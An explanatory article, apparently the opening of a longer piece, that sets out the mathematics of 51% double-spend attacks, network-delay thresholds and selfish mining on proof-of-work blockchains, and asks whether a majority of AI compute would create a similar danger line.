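# Majority-hashrate attacks on proof-of-work blockchains as an analogy for a majority of AI compute

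## Proof-of-work mining and the idea of a compute majority

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, without a bank or other central record-keeper. Proof-of-work blockchains, of which Bitcoin is the best known, use a computational race to decide who adds the next entries, so a participant's influence over the ledger is roughly proportional to its computing power. A participant with more than half of the total computing power can outpace all the others combined and replace recent entries with a different version. Doing so is called a majority attack, or 51% attack. Developers of artificial intelligence also compete for computing power, so one might suppose that a similar danger arises when one company or country holds more than half of it.

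The design comes from a person or group writing as Satoshi Nakamoto. *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), a message to a cryptography mailing list dated 1 November, announced a form of electronic cash that needed no trusted third party. Digital money is easy to copy, so an owner can sign the same coin over to two people without either of them being able to tell. Banks and mints prevent this by checking every payment against a central record. The paper itself, *Bitcoin*, proposed instead to announce every payment publicly and have the whole network agree on a single order of payments, so that the first use of a coin counts and any later one fails.

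To agree on a ledger, a network needs some way of counting votes. Counting computers by their network addresses would be unreliable, because one person can set up thousands of addresses at almost no cost, so Nakamoto chose to count work. The Bitcoin paper describes proof of work as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", and the majority's decision is the version of the ledger with the most computation behind it. The idea of a majority of computing power is therefore part of Bitcoin's own design.

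### Hashing as a lottery

The work consists of hashing. A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the digest. Bitcoin uses the hash function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, but even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a wanted digest. A miner, meaning a participant who competes to extend the ledger, gathers waiting payments into a batch (a block) and writes a short summary of it (the header), which includes an arbitrary number whose only purpose is to vary the input. The miner then hashes the header. If the digest, read as a number, is below a target set by the network's rules, the block qualifies. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

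*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example of a simplified proof-of-work puzzle. The task was to find a number which, when attached to the word "blockchain", gave a digest beginning with six zeros. An old computer tried 0, 1, 2 and so on, and succeeded on guess 10,730,896, after 54 seconds. With seven zeros, the same computer needed 934,224,175 guesses and an hour and 18 minutes. Each extra zero makes a guess sixteen times less likely to succeed, so the two puzzles take about 17 million and 268 million guesses on average. The first run was a little lucky and the second rather unlucky. Anyone can check either answer with one hash.

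Each guess is independent of the ones before it, so a miner that has failed a billion times is no closer to success than one that started a second ago. A miner's chance of finding the next block therefore depends only on how fast it guesses compared with other miners. It also loses no progress by dropping an unfinished attempt when another miner finds a block.

Hashrate is the speed of guessing, measured in hashes per second. The NIST primer puts the whole Bitcoin network at about 300 quadrillion hashes per second in 2015. A miner's hashrate share is the fraction of a blockchain's total mining power that it controls, alone or as part of a coalition. A miner that follows the rules and has a tenth of the hashrate should find about a tenth of the blocks in the long run, though in a single afternoon it might find none or several.

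### One payment, from broadcast to six confirmations

Suppose a buyer pays a dealer in bitcoin for a watch. The buyer's software signs the payment with a secret key and sends it to several nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger and enforce its rules. Each node checks that the signature is valid and the coins are unspent, then passes the payment on. Soon most of the network has the payment, and it waits in a queue.

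At this point the dealer has little more than a promise. The buyer could have signed a second payment that sends the same coins back to himself, and only one of the two can end up in the ledger. Bitcoin's developer guide, in *Payment Processing*, warns that fraudsters may get their preferred version into the ledger, and advises against trusting a payment at this stage without a risk analysis.

Meanwhile, miners put the payment into the blocks they are working on. After about ten minutes on average, one of them meets the target and broadcasts its block. The other nodes verify the work with a single hash, check every payment inside, and add the block to their copies of the ledger. They reject a block that breaks the rules, however much computing went into it. Each block header contains the digest of the previous header, which makes the ledger a chain. Altering an old payment would change its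 block's digest and break the link from the next block, and so on up to the present. Anyone who wants to change the record of the watch payment therefore has to redo the work for that block and every block since.

The successful miner collects a block reward, made up of newly created coins and the fees that payers attach to their transactions. The reward is an entry in the block, so it exists only if the block stays in the chain. According to *Block Chain*, another part of the developer guide, the miner has to wait at least 100 blocks before spending it, in case the network later discards the block.

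Blocks can be discarded without any attack. A new block takes seconds to reach the whole network, so two miners may each find one before hearing of the other's. Part of the network then treats one block as the latest, and the rest treats the other as the latest. Miners usually build on whichever they received first and keep the other in reserve. The tie lasts until someone finds the next block, which makes one branch longer. Nodes on the shorter branch then switch to the longer one, and the block they had been using is discarded.

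Nodes follow the valid chain with the most total work, though it is still called the "longest" chain, Nakamoto's term. According to Learn Me Bitcoin's *Longest Chain*, the first version of the software did count blocks, but developers later switched to measuring total work because the block count was open to manipulation. *Block Consensus*, a lecture by Osterrieder (2026), gives an example in which four blocks at difficulty 2 (eight units of work) beat five blocks at difficulty 1 (five units). Under the old count, a long run of low-difficulty blocks could have displaced a shorter run that took more work.

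The block on the losing branch is called an orphan block. It is valid but outside the accepted chain, so its miner earns nothing for it. The developer guide uses "stale" for such a block and keeps "orphan" for one whose predecessor a node has not yet seen, but many writers use "orphan" for both. A reorganization occurs when the network switches from one recent stretch of blocks to a competing stretch with more work behind it. Most reorganizations are one block deep and harm only the orphan block's miner. A payment that appeared only in the orphan block goes back into the queue, and some miner will probably include it soon.

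The dealer worries about a deliberate reorganization. Circle's *Blockchain Confirmations*, written for developers of payment software, describes how an attacker can pay for goods, receive them, and then trigger a reorganization that wipes out the payment. If the replacement blocks send the same coins elsewhere, the original payment cannot return from the queue, because its coins have already been spent. In this double spend, the dealer loses both the watch and the payment.

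The dealer therefore waits while miners add blocks on top of the one holding the payment. Each added block is a confirmation and increases the amount of work an attacker would have to redo. This is Nakamoto's definition, and it is the one used here. *Payment Processing* and *An Analysis of Attacks on Blockchain Consensus* (2016) also count the block that holds the payment, so six confirmations in those sources means five blocks on top. *Payment Processing* notes that the newest block is accidentally replaced "fairly often", so a payment in that block is still exposed, but that replacements two blocks deep were extremely rare as of March 2014. For high-value payments it recommends waiting for six confirmations, which takes about an hour, though it admits that the number is "somewhat arbitrary".

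Nothing special happens at the sixth block. A cautious house seller would wait longer, and a café might not wait at all. How much protection waiting provides depends on the attacker's share of the hashrate, and if that share is more than half, waiting only delays the attack.

### Difficulty adjustment and mining pools

Bitcoin uses difficulty adjustment to keep blocks about ten minutes apart as hardware gets faster and miners come and go. After every 2,016 blocks, nodes compare the time those blocks took with the intended two weeks. The puzzle becomes proportionally harder if the blocks came too quickly and easier if they came too slowly. A single adjustment can make it at most four times as hard or reduce its difficulty by at most three quarters. Extra machines therefore produce extra blocks only until the difficulty has adjusted to them.

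Mining is therefore a contest over a fixed prize. If every miner doubled its machines, the network would soon return to issuing blocks at the old rate, and each miner would earn what it earned before with twice the electricity bill. A miner gains from new equipment only to the extent that others fail to keep up. Its share of the network's computing is what matters, and the absolute amount matters mainly because it determines how expensive a given share is to acquire.

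Mining alone also brings very uneven income. A small miner may wait a long time between rewards, even if the average over many years is good. Most therefore join a mining pool, whose operator directs the machines of many miners and divides the proceeds. A toy puzzle in the NIST primer shows the principle. When four computers each searched a separate range of numbers for a digest with seven zeros, one of them succeeded in about ten minutes. A single machine had taken more than an hour, though some of the improvement was luck.

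*Mining*, from the same developer guide, explains how a pool checks that its members are really working. The operator sets them an easier target than the network's and pays them for each digest that meets it. If the target is a hundred times easier, the pool will receive on average a hundred such digests for every block it finds, and can pay a hundredth of its payout for each. The miners get small, regular payments, and the operator absorbs or smooths out the variation in income from luck.

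Mining pools make it harder to say who holds what share of the hashrate. Thousands of people may own the machines in a pool, but the operator generally supplies the block those machines work on. Under Stratum, a widely used protocol for communication between pools and miners, members cannot even inspect the payments in that block. Hashrate share therefore has to measure control rather than ownership. *New kids on the block* (2016), an analysis of several blockchains, points out that pools have a centralising effect, since a few large ones might together hold more than half of a network's computing power if they colluded, though no single member came near it.

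### From hashrate to AI compute

AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the processing those chips deliver. Training is the long computation that produces a system. Running the system, called inference, is the computation needed each time somebody uses it. The chips are mostly in large data centres, and here too the owner, the operator and the customer may be three different parties.

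Concern about who controls this equipment is part of a wider concern about power. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which AI systems displace human workers and a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions by choosing those systems' goals. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists three ways in which AI could let a single actor or small group acquire extreme power: unequal access to chips and data centres, unequal access to the AI systems themselves, and unequal ability to profit from them.

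Some people already reason directly from blockchains to AI compute. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), the founders of Gonka, a decentralised network for AI computing, argue that Bitcoin and Ethereum dealt with financial concentration by opening the underlying system to thousands of independent operators, and that "the same logic applies to compute". They say an open network of chips would limit any one company's power. Their argument calls for some caution because they have such a network to promote, but the idea is a natural one and does not depend on their business.

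The claim under examination is that an actor controlling more than half of the world's AI compute (a compute majority) would have crossed a danger line, as a miner does with more than half the hashrate. On this view, the actor could outpace everyone else combined only beyond that line.

Stead and Hobbs propose no such figure, and their framework does not need one. One half is appealing because it can be derived for Bitcoin and because more than half of anything is more than all the rest. But this arithmetic does not determine what a majority can do with its advantage. On a blockchain, the most-work rule determines this, since every node discards its own version of recent history when it receives one with more work. Anyone using the analogy has to show, rather than assume, that something plays the same role for AI compute.

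On a proof-of-work blockchain, an attacker with more than half of the hashrate is certain to be able to rewrite recent blocks, given enough time. But breaking the rules can become profitable well below one half, through selfish mining, in which a miner keeps newly found blocks secret so that others waste their work. Someone who watched only for a majority would miss this. For a compute majority, one should therefore ask both whether anything changes abruptly when an actor passes one half and whether the harm people fear begins there or somewhere else.

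## Why half the hashrate is a sharp line for rewriting a blockchain

The Bitcoin paper calculates how likely an attacker is to reverse a payment. Nakamoto treats this double spend as a race between two branches of the ledger. Honest miners, who follow the rules, extend the public branch, which contains the payment to the merchant. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly builds a branch to replace it.

An attacker controls a share q of the hashrate, and honest miners control the remaining share, p = 1 − q. If the attacker is z blocks behind, each new block reduces z by one with probability q or increases it by one with probability p, regardless of who found the earlier blocks. Nakamoto compares the attacker to a gambler with unlimited credit who starts in debt and keeps playing to try to break even.

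### The chance of catching up

Let x be the probability that an attacker one block behind ever draws level. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and draws level. With probability p, it falls two blocks behind and must make up one block twice, which has probability x². So x = q + px², which has two solutions, x = 1 and x = q/p. While q is smaller than p, the honest miners pull away on average, and x = q/p. Once q reaches p, the second solution is no longer below 1, and the attacker is certain to draw level eventually.

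An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times over, so its chance of ever catching up is (q/p)^z when its share of the hashrate, q, is below the honest miners' share, p, and 100% otherwise. An attacker six blocks behind has about a 0.6% chance with 30% of the hashrate. The chance rises to 30% with 45% of the hashrate, 79% with 49%, and 100% with 50% or more.

| Attacker's share | 6 blocks behind | 60 blocks behind | 600 blocks behind |
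|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 45% | 30% | 0.0006% | practically 0 |
| 49% | 79% | 9% | practically 0 |
| 49.9% | 98% | 79% | 9% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the six-block column, the attacker's chance rises steadily to 100%. In the 600-block column, it is still practically zero at 49% of the hashrate but reaches 100% at 50%. So one half is a sharp threshold, where a small change in share produces a large change in outcome, only when the attacker has very many blocks to make up. Strictly, the jump exists only in the limit as the number of blocks goes to infinity.

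Nakamoto counts an attack as successful once the attacker's chain matches the honest chain's length. Nodes do not switch chains on a tie, so the attacker needs one more block. This lowers the 30% attacker's chance of success from 0.6% to 0.3% but does not change the chance for an attacker with half the hashrate.

### How long a merchant should wait

A merchant who waits for z confirmations does not know how many blocks the attacker has secretly mined in the meantime. Nakamoto estimated this number by assuming that the honest miners took exactly the average time to find their z blocks. The number of blocks the attacker finds in that time then follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for counts of independent random events) with mean zq/p. To get the total risk, Nakamoto multiplied the probability of each possible number by the attacker's chance of catching up from there, then added the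 results.

If a merchant waits for six confirmations against an attacker with 30% of the hashrate, the attacker's secret branch will have about 2.6 blocks on average when the merchant ships. The attacker then has three or four blocks to make up, so the merchant's risk is far higher than the 0.6% chance of catching up from six blocks behind.

The attacker's chance of success is also higher than Nakamoto thought. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take the average time to find their blocks. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, dropped that assumption. He treated each block as the toss of a biased coin and counted how many tosses the attacker wins before the honest miners win their z-th, which gives a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson. The attacker's chance rises because the honest miners sometimes take longer than average, which gives the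 attacker more time to mine. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, gave a closed formula for the corrected probability and proved that it falls exponentially with z, which Nakamoto had stated without proof.

The table shows how many blocks a merchant needs to wait to get the risk below 0.1%, first using Nakamoto's calculation and then with the correction.

| Attacker's share | Nakamoto | Corrected |
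|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 15% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |
| 35% | 41 | 58 |
| 40% | 89 | 133 |
| 45% | 340 | 539 |

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco reprint Nakamoto's figure for 40% as 81, but the Bitcoin paper gives 89. Rosenfeld, unlike Nakamoto, counts the block that holds the payment as the first confirmation. He also gives the attacker one finished block at the start, so the two formulas remain comparable.

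The corrected wait roughly quadruples each time the attacker's distance from one half is halved. It is 32 blocks against a 30% attacker, 133 against a 40% attacker and 539 against a 45% attacker. This happens because, in Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's approximation for long waits, each extra block multiplies the risk by roughly 4pq, which is 0.84 for a 30% attacker and 0.99 for a 45% attacker. At 49% the merchant would need about 13,500 blocks, more than three months at ten minutes each. At 50% the factor is exactly 1, so waiting longer does not reduce the risk.

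Few merchants wait for thousands of blocks, though, and for a merchant who waits for a fixed number, the risk rises smoothly with the attacker's share of the hashrate. In Rosenfeld's table, the chance of a successful double spend after six confirmations is 2.3% for an attacker with 20% of the hashrate, 15.6% at 30%, 49.3% at 40%, 89.2% at 48% and 100% at one half. Each extra percentage point of hashrate adds a little over three points of risk between 30% and 40%, and a little over five close to one half. A merchant who relied on six confirmations would be seriously mistaken to feel safe just because nobody had yet reached 50%. Rosenfeld traces the customary six to two assumptions, that nobody is likely to gather more than 10% of the hashrate and that a risk under 0.1% is tolerable.

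The danger also grows gradually when measured in money. Rosenfeld calculated how large a payment could be before it was worth attacking. In his model, the attacker cheats five merchants at once and gives up if it hasn't succeeded after finding 20 blocks, losing the rewards for those blocks (25 bitcoins each at the time). With six confirmations, payments of up to 168,000 bitcoins were safe from an attacker with 10% of the hashrate. The limit fell to 539 bitcoins at 30%, 102 at 40%, 12 at 48% and zero at one half. Rosenfeld warns that these values depend on many modelling assumptions, and the five merchants and 20 blocks are plainly guesses. But the model does show that an attacker below one half always risks losing its rewards, while a majority can avoid that risk by continuing.

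In Rosenfeld's analysis, the risk depends on the number of confirmations and not on how long they take, so a blockchain with faster blocks would give the same protection sooner, though only up to a point because of network delay. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco point out, however, that if six confirmations take much longer than usual, a secret attacker has had longer to mine, so the merchant should revise the risk upwards. Nakamoto's formula is correct for the special case in which the confirmations arrive exactly on schedule.

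### How long a majority needs

An attacker with 51% of the hashrate is certain to overtake the honest chain eventually, but this can take a long time. The attacker gains an average of q − p blocks for every block that anyone finds, which is only 0.02 at 51%. Making up a six-block deficit therefore takes an average of 300 blocks, counting both sides, or about 50 hours at ten minutes each. At 60%, the gain is 0.2 per block, and the attacker needs an average of 30 blocks, or five hours. At exactly 50%, the attacker is certain to draw level, but the average time is infinite.

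The average catch-up time for a 51% attacker who starts six blocks behind is high because a few races last very long. About half are over within some 62 blocks, or ten hours. In the same time, about 39% of 49% attackers who start six blocks behind would also catch up. Any sequence of blocks that brings either attacker level contains exactly six more of the attacker's blocks than of the honest miners', so it is (49/51)^6, or 0.79, times as likely for the smaller attacker, however long the sequence is. Within ten hours, the two extra percentage points therefore improve an attacker's chances, but not out of proportion to their size.

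*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023), an economic analysis, models the cost of an attack as a function of its expected duration. It assumes that the difficulty stays fixed during the attack, in which case a majority succeeds with probability 1. It also distinguishes attackers by where their machines come from. An attacker who brings in all its machines from outside needs more hashrate than the whole existing network. One who takes over machines already mining there needs only a little more than half of the network's hashrate, because each machine that changes sides strengthens the attacker and weakens everyone else. The outside attacker finishes sooner because its machines add to the total hashrate. If it had 51% of the enlarged total, the two sides together would find a block about every five minutes until the difficulty adjusted, and the 300 blocks would take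 about a day.

How far back the payment lies matters as much as the attacker's margin. *Blockchain Double-Spend Attack Duration* (Brown, Peköz and Ross, 2020) relates an attack's length and its chance of success to both. A 60% attacker replacing a payment buried under 1,000 blocks would need 5,000 further blocks on average, about five weeks. Rosenfeld concedes that even a majority can fail if it cannot keep up its hashrate for long enough. He doubted that anyone would assemble so many machines and then hold them only briefly, but an attacker who rents machines by the hour is in that position.

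### What a majority can and cannot do

According to Nakamoto, an attacker who outpaces the honest miners can only try to change its own transactions, to take back money it recently spent. It cannot spend other people's coins without their signatures or create coins out of nothing, because nodes would reject the block.

Rosenfeld lists two powers of a majority that Nakamoto's calculation leaves out. The first is collecting every block reward. A majority can refuse to build on any block except its own, and because its branch always wins in the end, the other miners' blocks are orphaned. A miner with 51% of the hashrate could go from about half of the income to all of it. The second is excluding transactions. A miner with 40% can leave a payment out of its own blocks, but another miner will soon include it. A majority can also orphan any block that includes the payment, for as long as it remains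 a majority. If it excluded every transaction, it would halt the payment system.

So a merchant who has accepted the attacker's payment can lose money, and the attacker can stop ordinary users from paying anyone, but it cannot empty their accounts. The exception is users whose software does not check the rules itself, such as wallets that keep only the block headers and trust the branch with the most work. Nakamoto admits that an attacker can fool such a wallet with fabricated transactions for as long as the attacker overpowers the network, and recommends that businesses which receive frequent payments run their own nodes.

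Whether a majority would use these powers depends on its motives, which the mathematics of the race does not settle. Nakamoto thought a greedy attacker with a majority would earn more by following the rules, since it would receive more new coins than everyone else combined and would avoid ruining the value of its own wealth. Rosenfeld expected that if a majority did take all the rewards, the other miners would quit for lack of income. The majority's dominance would then be easier to maintain, until Bitcoin either collapsed or moved to modified rules. He therefore thought the attack suited people who want to destroy Bitcoin, either to protect the existing financial system or because they have bet on the price falling.

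### How network delay moves the line

The race as described so far assumes that honest miners learn of each other's blocks instantly. In practice blocks take time to travel, so honest miners sometimes produce competing blocks by accident, and the work on all but one of them is wasted. An attacker who runs all its machines together avoids this waste because each of its blocks builds on the last.

Let h be the rate at which honest miners find blocks, and D the longest time a block takes to reach all of them. After one honest miner finds a block, the others may need up to D to receive it, and the honest miners then need 1/h on average to find the next. In the worst case, the honest chain therefore grows by one block every D + 1/h on average, a rate of h/(1 + hD). An attacker wins the race if its block rate exceeds this, even if it is below h.

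Two groups proved in 2020 that this is the true limit. Nakamoto had analysed only one attack, the secret branch, so it remained possible that a cleverer attacker could succeed with less hashrate, for example by timing the release of blocks to keep the honest miners divided. Dembo, Kannan and colleagues (2020) ruled this out in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*. They divided the whole tree of blocks into pieces that each start from one honest block and otherwise contain only the attacker's blocks. No piece can grow faster than a single secret branch would, so if a secret branch loses the race against the honest miners, every piece does. Some honest blocks, which the paper calls Nakamoto blocks, therefore become permanent along with everything before them, although nobody can tell which blocks these are.

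In *Tight Consistency Bounds for Bitcoin*, Gaži, Kiayias and Russell (2020) independently reached the same threshold with different methods. Their threshold holds even against an attacker that knows in advance when every future block will appear and who will find it. They also note that the guarantee weakens as the attacker approaches the threshold, so here too the line is sharp only for someone who can wait a long time.

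How far the threshold falls below one half depends on how many blocks the whole network finds during one delay. For a slow blockchain with a block every 600 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds, the threshold is 49.8% of the total hashrate, so one half is a good approximation. At that share, out of 10,000 blocks, the honest miners find about 5,020 and the attacker about 4,980. The honest miners lose about 40 of theirs to collisions, which leaves the two sides about even.

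If the attacker and the honest miners together find one block per delay on average, the threshold falls to 38.2%. Out of every 1,000 blocks, the honest miners find 618, but under the worst delays their chain grows by only 382. The attacker's 382 blocks are enough to match it, so the honest miners cannot protect the ledger despite their majority of the hashrate.

This second case is plausible. Gaži and colleagues write that Bitcoin's ten-minute interval is much longer than typical network delays, while newer proof-of-work designs, including Ethereum at the time, chose intervals close to the delay to process more transactions. Dembo and colleagues describe block speed as a trade-off with security. Rosenfeld's remark about faster blockchains assumed no delay, so it doesn't account for this trade-off. Before 2020 nobody could say how bad the trade-off was. At one block per delay, the best earlier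 bound that Gaži and colleagues cite guaranteed safety only against attackers with less than about 16% of the hashrate, leaving the range from there to 38% uncertain.

The 38% figure is still a worst case, because it assumes that the attacker can delay every honest block for the maximum time and that honest mining is spread over many small miners. A large pool wastes less work because it learns of its own blocks at once. *The Longest-Chain Protocol Under Random Delays* (2021) makes a similar point about network delays, the longest of which may be far longer than typical ones, so a threshold calculated from the maximum can be too pessimistic. The more realistic threshold for a fast blockchain therefore probably lies between 38% and one half, depending on the network.

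*Security Limits of Mining Before Validation in Nakamoto Consensus* (Zhou, Xiao and Qin, 2026) goes in the other direction. It considers miners who start building on a new block before they finish checking it, which gives them a head start on the next reward. An attacker can exploit this by publishing an invalid block. Honest miners build on it until they discover the fault, then discard everything they added. One invalid block can thus eliminate several honest ones, so the attacker does not have to match them block for block. Mining on an invalid block caused temporary splits in Bitcoin in July 2015, though on a smaller scale than the paper considers.

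If all honest miners behave this way, safety also requires that the attacker find fewer than one block on average in the time allowed for checking. For Bitcoin, at ten minutes a block, this would lower the threshold only if checking a block could take more than about 20 minutes. On the fast blockchain above, it would do so if checking could take more than about 2.6 network delays. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker choose the slowest permitted checking time for each miner, but they do not claim that a real attacker could build blocks that produce every such pattern of checking times.

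All these proofs divide miners into honest ones, who follow the rules, and attackers, who may do anything. Gaži and colleagues point out that the proofs cover otherwise honest miners who break the rules for profit, for instance by withholding blocks, only if those miners count as attackers from the start.

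## Selfish mining: how a miner below one half can earn more than its share

Honest miners can protect a blockchain's history while they hold most of the hashrate, but this doesn't show that miners have a reason to stay honest. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) gave a full account of an attack they called selfish mining, which can earn a pool with less than half of the hashrate more than its proportional share of the block rewards. For some years, the common view had been that such a pool could earn only its share, and so had nothing to gain by breaking the rules. According to a 2022 post about Colordag, a proposed defence, people in the Bitcoin community had mentioned such attacks as early as 2010.

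A selfish pool keeps its newly found blocks secret and releases them when this will make other miners' blocks worthless. It aims to collect more of the block rewards than its hashrate would normally bring, and it does not need to reverse a payment or cheat a merchant to do so.

### What the pool does with a hidden block

In Eyal and Sirer's model, one selfish pool has a share α of the hashrate and all other miners follow the rules. The pool bases its decisions only on its lead, which is how much longer its private branch is than the public one.

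At the start the pool has no lead, and everyone is trying to extend the same latest block. If an honest miner finds the next block, the pool accepts it and starts again from there. If the pool finds it, the pool keeps it secret and begins work on the block after it, while the honest miners are still trying to extend the old one.

The pool now has a lead of one block, the only point at which its strategy is risky. With probability α it finds a second block and extends its lead to two. Otherwise an honest miner finds a competing block, and the pool immediately publishes its hidden block, creating a tie between two branches of one block each.

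In a tie, the pool mines on its own block. The honest miners build on whichever block reached them first, so they split. The tie-breaking share, γ, is the fraction of honest mining power that builds on the pool's block. The next block settles the matter in one of three ways:

- The pool finds it, publishes it at once and collects two rewards. The honest miners lose a block.
- An honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block. The pool and that miner collect one reward each, and the competing honest block becomes an orphan.
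- An honest miner finds it on top of the honest block. The honest miners collect two rewards and the pool loses its block.

Once the pool leads by two blocks, it can no longer lose the race. If the honest miners find a block, the pool publishes both of its own. Its branch is then one block longer than the public one, so every node switches to it and the honest block becomes an orphan. If the pool instead extends its lead to three or more, it releases one hidden block for each block the honest miners find until its lead is back to two, then publishes the rest when they find another. For example, a pool that finds three blocks in a row can publish one when the honest miners find their first block and the other two when they find their second. It collects three rewards, and the honest miners get nothing.

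### Why wasting blocks pays

Suppose the pool has 40% of the hashrate and γ is 0, so every honest miner sides against it in a tie. Out of every 1,000 blocks found, the pool finds about 400 and the honest miners about 600. Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the system is in each of the situations above. Their probabilities imply that the pool loses about 59 of its blocks and the honest miners lose about 236 of theirs, which leaves 341 pool blocks and 364 honest ones.

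The pool now has fewer rewards than the 400 it would have collected honestly, but the ledger has grown by only 705 blocks, and the pool has 48.4% of them. Because the ledger is growing more slowly, Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment makes the puzzle easier until blocks join at the usual rate again. The pool then gets 484 of every 1,000 blocks added, about a fifth more than its fair 400, while the honest miners get 516 instead of 600.

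Selfish mining therefore pays if the honest miners lose a larger fraction of their blocks than the pool loses of its own. Each time the pool hides a first block, it risks only that block. The pool loses it if the honest miners find the next two blocks and build the second on their own branch, which happens with probability (1 − γ)(1 − α)².

But the pool also wastes honest blocks, in two ways. With probability α it reaches a lead of two, and the honest miners then find an average of (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) blocks before the lead falls back to one, all of which are wasted. With probability 1 − α there is a tie instead, and the honest miners lose one block if the next one extends the pool's branch. For the 40% pool with γ at 0, the pool loses an average of 0.36 blocks for each first block it hides, and the honest miners lose 1.44, which is four times as many with only one and a half times the hashrate.

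### The formula and the threshold

For a pool with less than half of the hashrate, Eyal and Sirer's formula for its share of the rewards, R, is:

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

They checked it with a simulation of 1,000 equal miners, some of whom formed the selfish pool, and the results matched. Setting R equal to α gives the share at which selfish mining and honest mining pay the same:

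α = (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

This threshold is one third when γ is 0, one quarter when γ is 1/2, and zero when γ is 1. The table shows the pool's share of the rewards for each of these values of γ.

| Pool's hashrate share | Rewards, γ = 0 | Rewards, γ = 1/2 | Rewards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 35% | 36.7% | 41.6% | 46.6% |
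| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| 45% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 70.9% |

With γ at 0, a pool slightly above the one-third threshold gains almost nothing, and a pool with 35% of the hashrate earns 1.7 percentage points more than its share. The gain grows quickly as the pool approaches one half.

γ matters most for small pools, because they rarely get beyond a lead of one and so depend on ties. It is a matter of communication rather than computing power. The pool reacts only after an honest miner has published a block, so one might expect its own block to arrive late almost everywhere. Eyal and Sirer argue that a clever operator can avoid this by connecting many cheap computers to the network that do no mining. These listen for new honest blocks, refuse to pass them on and spread the pool's hidden block instead. With enough of them, γ would approach 1 and the threshold would approach zero, so a pool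 of any size could profit.

Eyal and Sirer concluded that Bitcoin as it stood was open to selfish mining by groups of any size. They argued from what an operator could do and did not measure γ on the live network. In the abstract of the journal version, *Majority Is Not Enough* (2018), they write a little more cautiously that selfish mining "may be feasible" at any size unless one makes certain assumptions. Others have picked a middle value for γ. *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), an economic model of mining, uses γ = 1/2 and therefore a threshold of one quarter.

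Even when γ = 0, the most favourable case for Bitcoin, every pool with between one third and one half of the hashrate can profit from breaking the rules.

### Better strategies and other sources of income

Eyal and Sirer's strategy isn't the best one available to the pool. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) treated selfish mining as a decision problem. After every new block, the pool chooses whether to give up its branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie with it, or wait. They computed strategies whose income is within a tiny margin of the maximum.

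The best strategies create ties more often and sometimes keep mining on the hidden branch after the pool falls behind. For example, a pool with 35% of the hashrate and γ at 0 should keep mining on its single hidden block when the public branch reaches two blocks, and give up only when it reaches three. The improvement over the original strategy is modest. With γ at 0, a pool with 47.5% of the hashrate earns 80.2% of the rewards instead of 78.3%, and a pool with exactly one third earns 33.7% instead of breaking even.

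Sapirshtein and colleagues also showed that no strategy can earn a share above α/(1 − α), because each of the pool's blocks can displace at most one honest block. For a 40% pool this ceiling is 66.7%, which it can reach only if γ is 1. At one half the ceiling is 100%, the share a majority can take by ignoring everyone else's blocks.

The threshold at γ = 1/2 depends on how honest miners choose between tied branches. Under Bitcoin's rule, they keep the block they received first, so the pool can win some of them over only if it has a competing block ready when the honest block appears. If it catches up later, they stay with the honest block. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that the threshold remains at 25% under this rule. If honest miners instead chose at random, as Eyal and Sirer propose, half of them would also move to a pool branch that had caught up late. This gives the pool extra chances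 and lowers the threshold to 23.21%.

Sakurai, Nakai and Shudo (2026), in *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining*, gave each case its own γ, one for ties in which the honest miners catch up with the pool and one for ties in which the pool catches up with them. For every combination of the two values, they proved that the threshold lies within a range less than 0.1 percentage points wide. Earlier proofs covered only the case where all honest miners build on the honest block in a tie, and placed the threshold between 30.8% and 45.5%. The new formulas confirm the 23.21% figure when both values are 1/2 and give about 32.9% when both are 0. The 2026 proofs assume that only one miner deviates.

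Network delay lowers the threshold for selfish mining, as it does the threshold for rewriting history. Under Sakurai and colleagues' formula, the 32.9% threshold would fall to about 30.7% if honest miners lost one in ten of their blocks to accidental collisions.

Sapirshtein and colleagues argue that with any delay in spreading blocks, the threshold falls to zero. In their proof, the miner behaves honestly until a very long accidental fork leaves it one block behind. It then has so many rewards at stake that it should try to catch up instead of accepting the public branch. This gives a miner of any size some advantage, but such long forks are extremely rare when blocks take ten minutes to mine and seconds to travel. A small miner would therefore gain almost nothing, so the zero threshold is not much cause for alarm.

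The thresholds are also based on the assumption that every block is worth the same. This is roughly true while newly created coins make up most of the reward, but Bitcoin's supply of new coins is shrinking towards zero, after which miners will earn only transaction fees. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) notes that when fees are the only income, the threshold can be arbitrarily low. Fees vary from block to block, so a miner could risk little income by hiding low-fee blocks and publishing high-fee ones immediately.

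A selfish pool can also raise its γ by leaving some fees unclaimed in its block. This in effect bribes "petty compliant" miners, who follow the rules except that, in a tie, they choose the branch that leaves them more fees to collect. *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes earlier research on these miners.

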